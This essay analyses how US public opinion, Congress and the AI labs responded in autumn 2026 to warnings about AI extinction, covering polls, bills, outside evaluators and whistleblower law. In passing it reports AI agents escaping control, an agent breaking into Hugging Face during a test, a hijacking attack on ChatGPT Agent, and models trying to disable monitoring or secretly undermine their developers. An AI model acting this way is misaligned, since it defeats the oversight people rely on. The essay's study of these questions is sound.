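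By November the subject had to compete with other news, even on a podcast about AI. *Machine Gods*, made with the American broadcaster NPR, began on 21 October with an episode about AI agents that had escaped control. Five of its first 11 episodes covered an unrelated story about Nvidia's chief executive, according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026).

People who had already taken a side kept arguing. Steven Pinker published his new essay against predictions of doom on 23 November. The next day, Freedom Bunker reported that Kevin Bass, a researcher who had been investigating what he calls the "Anthropic Network" since September, was still tracing grants to journalists. But we can't tell from these examples whether the millions of people who saw Coxon's post in September still thought about it in November. Weekly counts of internet searches would be a better guide, especially if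 they separated searches for Coxon's name from searches about extinction.

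## Did the warnings change public opinion and policy?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, because people had been turning against AI all year for other reasons and pollsters rarely ask the same question twice.

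### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Measuring a change in opinion takes at least two polls that ask the same question, because a small difference in wording may shift the answers more than any news does. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare.

The most relevant repeated poll question is YouGov's, which asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 per cent to 44. YouGov had published these figures by 15 September, so at most a week of its polling, and possibly none, took place after Coxon's post. The comparison also spans about three years, so it can't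 show how much of the increase among liberals came from September's news.

Fear of extinction from AI seems to have faded among the public as a whole between 2023 and the end of 2024, while governments were losing interest in the risk. A YouGov poll in April 2023 found 46 per cent of adults concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs, though the two polls may not have recruited people in the same way.

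Pew Research Center (2026) asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the first poll, and the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared before the second, so ChatGPT, the warnings or both could explain the rise. The figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. Pew's latest poll ended on 28 June 2026, ten weeks before Coxon's post.

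Two other questions allow narrower before-and-after comparisons around September. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about as large, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 per cent in Quinnipiac's March release of the same title.

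Neither question mentions extinction, so people may have become more afraid of it without changing their answers. But if the warnings had turned many people against AI in general, at least one of these figures should have changed more.

### Can 73 per cent and 33 per cent both be right?

Quinnipiac also found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, only 33 per cent said that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The polls asked different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that Americans became less worried in those two weeks.

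Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could say both that she is concerned and that the risk is not high. Some people also use "concerned" to report how likely they think an outcome is, while others use it to report how terrible it would be. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to worry that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to accept.

The polls give roughly similar results when we compare only the strongest answers, and about a third of Americans seem to regard extinction by AI as a grave danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 per cent were very concerned. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico, in which 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk. The total of 37 per cent is close to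 ABC's 33. The 63 per cent in many headlines also includes the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk.

Many people also say other causes of extinction are likely. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 per cent said the same of nuclear weapons and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. Readers who find the alien figure implausible have reason to be cautious about taking the AI figure literally.

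Many people who give these answers don't seem to act on them. In a poll of registered voters from early summer 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Those who thought extinction likely may have expected it in the distant future, or thought no politician could prevent it. They may also have chosen the strongest available answer to express a general dislike of AI.

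Two other polls in the table, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), asked about AI's dangers more broadly. YouGov conducted its poll for the *Economist*.

| Poll | When | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
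| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | Published by 15 Sept 2026 | – | Same question as in 2024 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Politico/Public First, in Blaze Media | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 37% significant or almost certain, 26% moderate |
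| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried that they will |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 Sept 2026 | – | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 Sept 2026 | – | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
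| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 Oct 2026 | 2,545 adults, half of them for some questions | How great the risk of human extinction from AI's growth is | 33% high |

### Warnings, break-ins, jobs and data centres

Much of this fear existed before Coxon's post. Besides the voters who told The Argument in June that extinction was likely, 41 per cent of adults had told YouGov in March that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though that question didn't name AI, so the result can't be compared with September's figures.

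Fear of job losses had been growing for longer. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64 to 71 per cent between August 2024 and June 2026. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Losing faith in their own prospects might make people more likely to believe warnings about extinction, or people who are generally pessimistic may give pessimistic answers to both kinds of question. A poll taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

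Opposition to data centres is easier to separate from the warnings. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons people offered in their own words: 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels". That seems right, since people can object to a data centre's noise and water use without believing that AI will kill them.

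The effect of the break-ins at other companies is the hardest to separate from the effect of the warnings, because Coxon and his supporters used the break-ins as their main example. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. People may have learned about the hacking from the summer's news, the warnings, or both.

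A pollster who happened to be interviewing people on 8 September could compare those who answered just before the thread with those who answered just after. The break-ins, the job market and the data centres were practically the same on the 7th as on the 9th, so a difference between the two groups would mostly come from the thread. The comparison would measure only the thread's effect in the first few days, and people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late, but it would still be more informative than another national percentage.

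Without it, the repeated questions support at most a modest effect. The events of September made extinction by AI a normal subject of conversation and probably persuaded some people, but the polls show no sign of a sudden, widespread change of opinion. Only a minority seem to have dismissed the warnings as advertising. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were issuing them as a marketing stunt.

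People outside the United States also feared AI. In early November, 59 per cent of 1,800 Russian adults said that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). The oldest respondents were the most likely to think so. Nobody seems to have asked Russians the same question before September, so this poll can't show whether the American warnings influenced them.

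### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics such as Jack Stilgoe have long objected that the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. If they are right, the attention the warnings got in September left less for people AI was already hurting.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about various dangers.

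The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The best available evidence on public concern therefore goes against the critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms.

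The experiments are weaker evidence about attention, which is limited in a way that worry isn't. A participant can rate extinction as more worrying without rating biased hiring software as less worrying. But if a Senate committee can hold ten hearings a year and gives four to extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if every senator is as worried about bias as before. Participants also read a few headlines, which differs from weeks of continuous coverage, and the researchers measured their reactions soon afterward.

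Some polls from the autumn are consistent with the experiments. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS also found more people worried about misuse than about AI models acting on their own. In September, an Associated Press poll found about two-thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Concern about a present harm therefore grew among Democrats while they were also becoming more afraid of extinction.

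Extinction warnings hadn't crowded other AI issues out of Congress either. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published in November, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Congress to press for laws on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights, as well as on the safety of the most powerful models. This doesn't properly test the critics' claim, because we don't know what legislators would have done if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. They might have held more hearings on discrimination, or ignored AI altogether.

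### Did the government act in haste?

Kuran and Sunstein warn that a cascade of public alarm can push governments to pass hasty and excessive laws, partly because officials fear that staying calm will look callous. They cite Love Canal as an example.

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and opposed regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress a week after Coxon's post. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. But the midterms were approaching, and the House was in recess until November. By 16 September the window for Congress to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

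The most drastic bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had announced it before Coxon posted. It would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). With a hostile president and no consensus in Congress, the bill had no chance of passing that autumn.

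The White House's responses were milder. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue an AI dialogue. The two sides were to talk again by November. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

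These measures were quick but hardly excessive. Both let the government show concern without restricting anyone, which suggests that officials felt some pressure to respond. Politicians who want to calm the public can also benefit from a promise that requires little of them, so the accord doesn't show that Trump had changed his mind.

The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like the kind of law Kuran and Sunstein had in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers of the most powerful systems to slow or shut them down, and would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

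The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others, but the break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A hurried response to a frightening story could easily have this kind of gap. But four months later the bill was still in committee, so Congress had time to correct it.

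A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was delayed for a more ordinary reason, a dispute over state powers that could have arisen without any warnings about extinction. As introduced, the bill would have created federal oversight of advanced AI and barred states from imposing certain new duties on developers. Lieu wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. In November one of the bill's sponsors proposed keeping state laws that protect people better, but had not yet published the text.

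Three months is too short to judge Kuran and Sunstein's prediction. Congress passed the Superfund law more than two years after the first emergency at Love Canal, and legislation about AI will probably take longer for two reasons. The families at Love Canal could tell reporters about their sick children, whereas nobody can interview the victims of an extinction that hasn't happened. Moving the families was also an obvious remedy, while Americans disagree about what to do about AI. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent to continue it. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more choices, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

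### What did people vote for in November?

The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas his party would issue.

According to Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, and a voter can have several major factors. CBS News (2026) analysed its own exit polls and attributed the result mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, even though he wants Congress to act on AI and so has good reason to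 give it the credit. His estimate seems more plausible than the exit poll taken at face value.

The clearest votes concerned data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio, according to the survey researchers in Talking Points Memo. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party and ideology. Candidates' views on other subjects may explain part of this correlation.

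Here legislation did follow a rapid shift in opinion, as Kuran and Sunstein would predict. People could see the buildings and their own electricity bills, so examples came to mind easily, and neighbours could learn from one another. Whether a complete ban is excessive depends on the costs to each community. A present harm led to binding rules within about a year, while the danger of extinction had led to a voluntary accord. If either issue distracted politicians from the other, it seems that the present harm distracted them from extinction.

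The election raised hopes for wider rules. Committee leaders promised investigations, but Lau and colleagues report that some of them were also lobbying against a special AI committee, which would have taken work away from their own. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, among other things. Congress was also considering tighter controls on the export of AI chips. A scandal about Nvidia and Chinese intelligence, unrelated to extinction, increased support for those controls.

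On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and said Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive levels of capability. Brockman's signature is more surprising than Altman's because he had helped fund the campaign against strict AI rules. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Sanders then called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause. He told his colleagues that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. In July it had been unclear whether any candidate could win votes on the subject. If other politicians accept Sanders's reading of the election, more of them will repeat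 the warnings, whether or not they privately believe them.

### Is concern about extinction becoming a party marker?

In 2020, Critch and Krueger worried that belief in the risk of extinction from AI would become a party marker, so that people could guess how someone votes from whether she holds it. Polls from 2026 give different impressions depending on the question asked.

| Question | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap in points |
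|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico, September) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Concerned about a technology ending the human race (YouGov, March) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, in Landymore) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause AI development (Politico, in Landymore) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| High risk of extinction (ABC, in The Pulse of NH) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
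| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, September) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Politico compared 2024 Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters, the September YouGov poll on AI ending the human race compared liberals and conservatives, and the other polls compared supporters of different parties. These groups only partly overlap, so the table doesn't show that the gap widened over time. CBS reported that views didn't closely follow partisanship, and a Clearer Thinking study found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

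Of the figures here, only YouGov's show a change. In 2023 conservatives were three points more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 they were 17 points less likely. Almost all of this shift came from liberals becoming more worried. Conservatives had not become more dismissive, as they would have if the whole party had learned to treat the warnings as a hoax. Trump's remarks that September also came too late to explain much of the gap. Liberals may have turned against an industry that had become close to Trump, followed politicians such as Sanders, or reacted more quickly than conservatives to AI's progress.

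Americans divide by party much more sharply over Trump's handling of AI than over its dangers. In the ABC poll, 92 per cent of Democrats disapproved of his handling, while about two-thirds of Republicans approved, including 80 per cent of MAGA supporters and 49 per cent of other Republicans. The parties were closer on regulation, with 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans saying that the federal government was doing too little.

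Some politicians are trying to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined an event about AI in Washington on 15 September. Wiblin lists three Republican senators who have led efforts to act on AI, including Josh Hawley. Their support is useful to the people giving the warnings because it is unexpected. A Democratic senator whose voters expected her to warn of extinction might do so 90 per cent of the time when the danger was serious and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Her warning should then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious only from 10 per cent to about 11. A Republican's dismissal would be equally uninformative if his party expected it.

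People can also judge a warning by the reputation of the party associated with it. In October, 26 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 49 per cent trusted neither. In April the two parties had been about even. The Democrats' lead may help the warnings a little at first, but in CBS's exit polls just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of the party, even as it won. Those voters might dismiss a warning from the party that they would have considered from a scientist.

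Partisanship would also affect what Congress can pass. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a strict AI law, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some of those Republicans may already be privately worried about extinction, but they will find it harder to vote for the law if doing so comes to look like siding with the Democrats.

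## Which institutions could keep public concern in line with the evidence?

If belief in the danger becomes a sign of party loyalty, voters will want evidence from someone neither party controls. In 1999 Kuran and Sunstein proposed a public source of such evidence, and ways for Congress, the executive branch and the courts to slow a panic. They cited an estimate that the US government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost, and hoped better priorities would achieve this. But they were thinking of chemicals, plane crashes and other dangers that scientists can measure.

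### Five reforms and a lawsuit

Each reform would interrupt a cascade at a different point. Kuran and Sunstein also defended lawsuits against people who knowingly spread false alarms about a product.

| Proposal | What it should prevent | Nearest counterpart for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists review the evidence behind an agency's plans | Officials acting on a claim because everyone repeats it | Outside reviews of the labs' own risk reports |
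| A public website gives the probability of each risk and the arguments on both sides | People learning about a danger only from one another | The *International AI Safety Report* |
| Agencies compare a rule's costs with its benefits | Expensive rules that do little good | No binding federal rule on extinction to review |
| A committee of Congress ranks all risks | Legislators giving in to alarm about one danger | Proposals for a committee on AI alone |
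| Courts strike down rules that do more harm than good | Rules based on unfounded fears | No binding federal rule on extinction to review |
| Companies sue over claims the speaker knows to be false | Campaigners profiting from a panic they started | None |

The website, Kuran and Sunstein's most ambitious idea, would have a top layer that a high-school student could follow and links to the details for experts. They wanted a private body to run it, like the one behind the magazine *Consumer Reports*, because a government site would have more trouble staying out of party politics. The site would also publish anonymous surveys beside deliberately non-anonymous ones, so readers could see where people said one thing in public and another in private. The site's probabilities would weaken informational cascades, and the surveys would weaken reputational ones.

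The committee would have power over laws and spending, and would compare dangers with one another. The committees that members of Congress discussed in 2026 would cover only AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he wants one. A committee that handles only AI has a reason to make AI seem important, while one that also handled pandemics and heart disease would have to say what it would give up to spend more on AI.

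Lawsuits over false claims would work poorly for warnings about AI. Twelve states already let food producers sue over such claims, but usually only if the speaker knew they were false. That would be hard to prove against someone who sincerely predicted extinction. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that the possibility of being sued might stop knowledgeable people from discussing real dangers. An engineer who could be sued by a trillion-dollar company would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

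### A shared statement of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the science on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and the existing safeguards. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit asked for the series. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes.

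The series discusses extinction under the broader subject of loss of control, one risk among many. Its first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Kuran and Sunstein wanted their website to present scientific disputes this way. They also wanted it to give a probability that a student could look up, but experts who disagree this much can't supply one.

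The series is also slow. Kuran and Sunstein chose the web because a frightening claim can spread faster than anyone can print a reply. The 2026 edition came out in February, so it covers neither the summer's break-ins nor Coxon's thread in September. The series' team has published shorter updates between editions, which would be better suited to such events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published in July, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, but it mostly lists what scientists still need to find out.

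### Governments that test models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. They work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI has tested its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when the team combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, about half of its attacks succeeded. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

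An outside team thus found a danger that the company had missed. But these tests are about misuse and security, and linking them to extinction takes further argument. A model that can hack well would be harder to contain if it had bad aims, but the test doesn't measure whether it has them.

Government institutes depend on companies for access to their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision worried people in the institute and elsewhere in the British government, but they couldn't overrule it.

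Even with better access, evaluators would still be relying on immature tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting where it was run. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable when researchers test groups of agents instead of single models.

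### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic compared the plan to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic conceded that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

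The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

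On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove narrow categories of information. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

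OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table sets them beside METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or model architecture |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
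| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

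In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work but said the assessors had far less access than an employee has. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, for example, and none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, and discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI says it designed the terms with the assessors' input, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to source code, training data and the engineers responsible.

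Talking to engineers helps outside evaluators only if the engineers feel safe answering. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, nervous engineers will probably tell Apollo less. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

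An evaluator's criticism deserves more weight than its praise when the company being evaluated can influence publication. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), so readers can't know whether a harsher version would have appeared. By contrast, Anthropic had little reason to want METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* published, because in it METR told the company that its February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

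Some evaluators are testing a step in the argument that AI could cause extinction, though none is trying to estimate the chance of it. That step is the assumption that engineers can't reliably check what aims a model has acquired. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, and whether anyone would notice if the models tried. If Apollo finds hidden misbehaviour that OpenAI had missed, the assumption becomes more credible. If it finds none, current models look somewhat safer, but people would still need a reason to think the result holds for much more capable ones.

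Financial ties to labs are another weakness. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can more easily risk annoying a lab.

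Laws may eventually replace some of these promises. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would also require independent reviews, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The wording of such rules will matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. A court may obtain more information than any evaluator, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents it doesn't want to share. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that involved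 a loss of control.

### Who protects an employee with a warning?

Evaluators can't help much if the people who know most stay silent. Whistleblower laws protect staff from punishment by their employers only when they report certain things to certain people, so most public warnings about extinction aren't covered.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers when they report concerns to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which includes an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

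Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably fell outside this group. Evan Hubinger's job is closer to what the law describes, but he gave his estimate of the chance of extinction in a reply on X rather than a report to the attorney general, so he was relying mostly on Anthropic's tolerance.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and contractors. It would protect them when they report security flaws, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

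That last category matters because the risks that worry AI staff often come from legal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help the employees who signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, because what they feared wasn't yet against the law. An engineer who reports that her company ignored a model's attempts to disable its monitoring has described a specific danger. But even the wider wording may not cover a forecast, such as a claim that the race between companies will probably kill everyone by 2035, because that is an opinion about systems that nobody has built. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and so had no wrongdoing to disclose.

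Congress could also protect sincere opinions about risk, while letting companies punish employees who leak trade secrets. Employees would risk less by warning, so each warning would be less convincing, but silence would be stronger evidence that the danger wasn't serious. In the earlier example, the engineer would lose her job for warning, and her warning raises a listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger from 10 per cent to 47. Her silence would lower it to about 7. If protection raised her chance of warning from 40 to 80 per cent when the danger was serious, and from 5 to 20 per cent when it wasn't, a warning would raise the estimate only to 31 per cent. Silence would lower it to 3. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how many unfounded warnings protection would encourage.

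To be fair to both sides, such a law would also have to protect employees who call the danger exaggerated. They have no violation to report either, and at a safety institute they could face worse consequences for their opinion than Hubinger did for his.

### Asking staff without naming them

Kuran and Sunstein's paired surveys would be most useful inside the frontier labs, because existing surveys of AI researchers mostly miss the labs' staff. An outside body would have to run them, since employees worried about the privacy of their phones won't trust a questionnaire from their employer. An embedded evaluator could do this, and could publish results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

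A survey inside a lab can still give unreliable results. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for relying on a staff survey about the use of AI models, with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Staff who want AI development to slow down might also exaggerate their fears if they expect the results to make headlines, and those who want their shares to rise might understate theirs.

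Recorded forecasts would make such shading easier to detect. Every January, employees could privately give an evaluator their p(doom) and their probabilities for events that will be settled within the year, such as an agent getting out of a test environment. The evaluator would publish the spread of answers immediately and score the short-term forecasts in December. Nobody could score the p(doom), but readers could compare it with the executives' public statements. If the median employee privately put extinction at 15 per cent while executives called it a remote possibility, or the reverse, readers would learn something from the gap even if every estimate was wrong.

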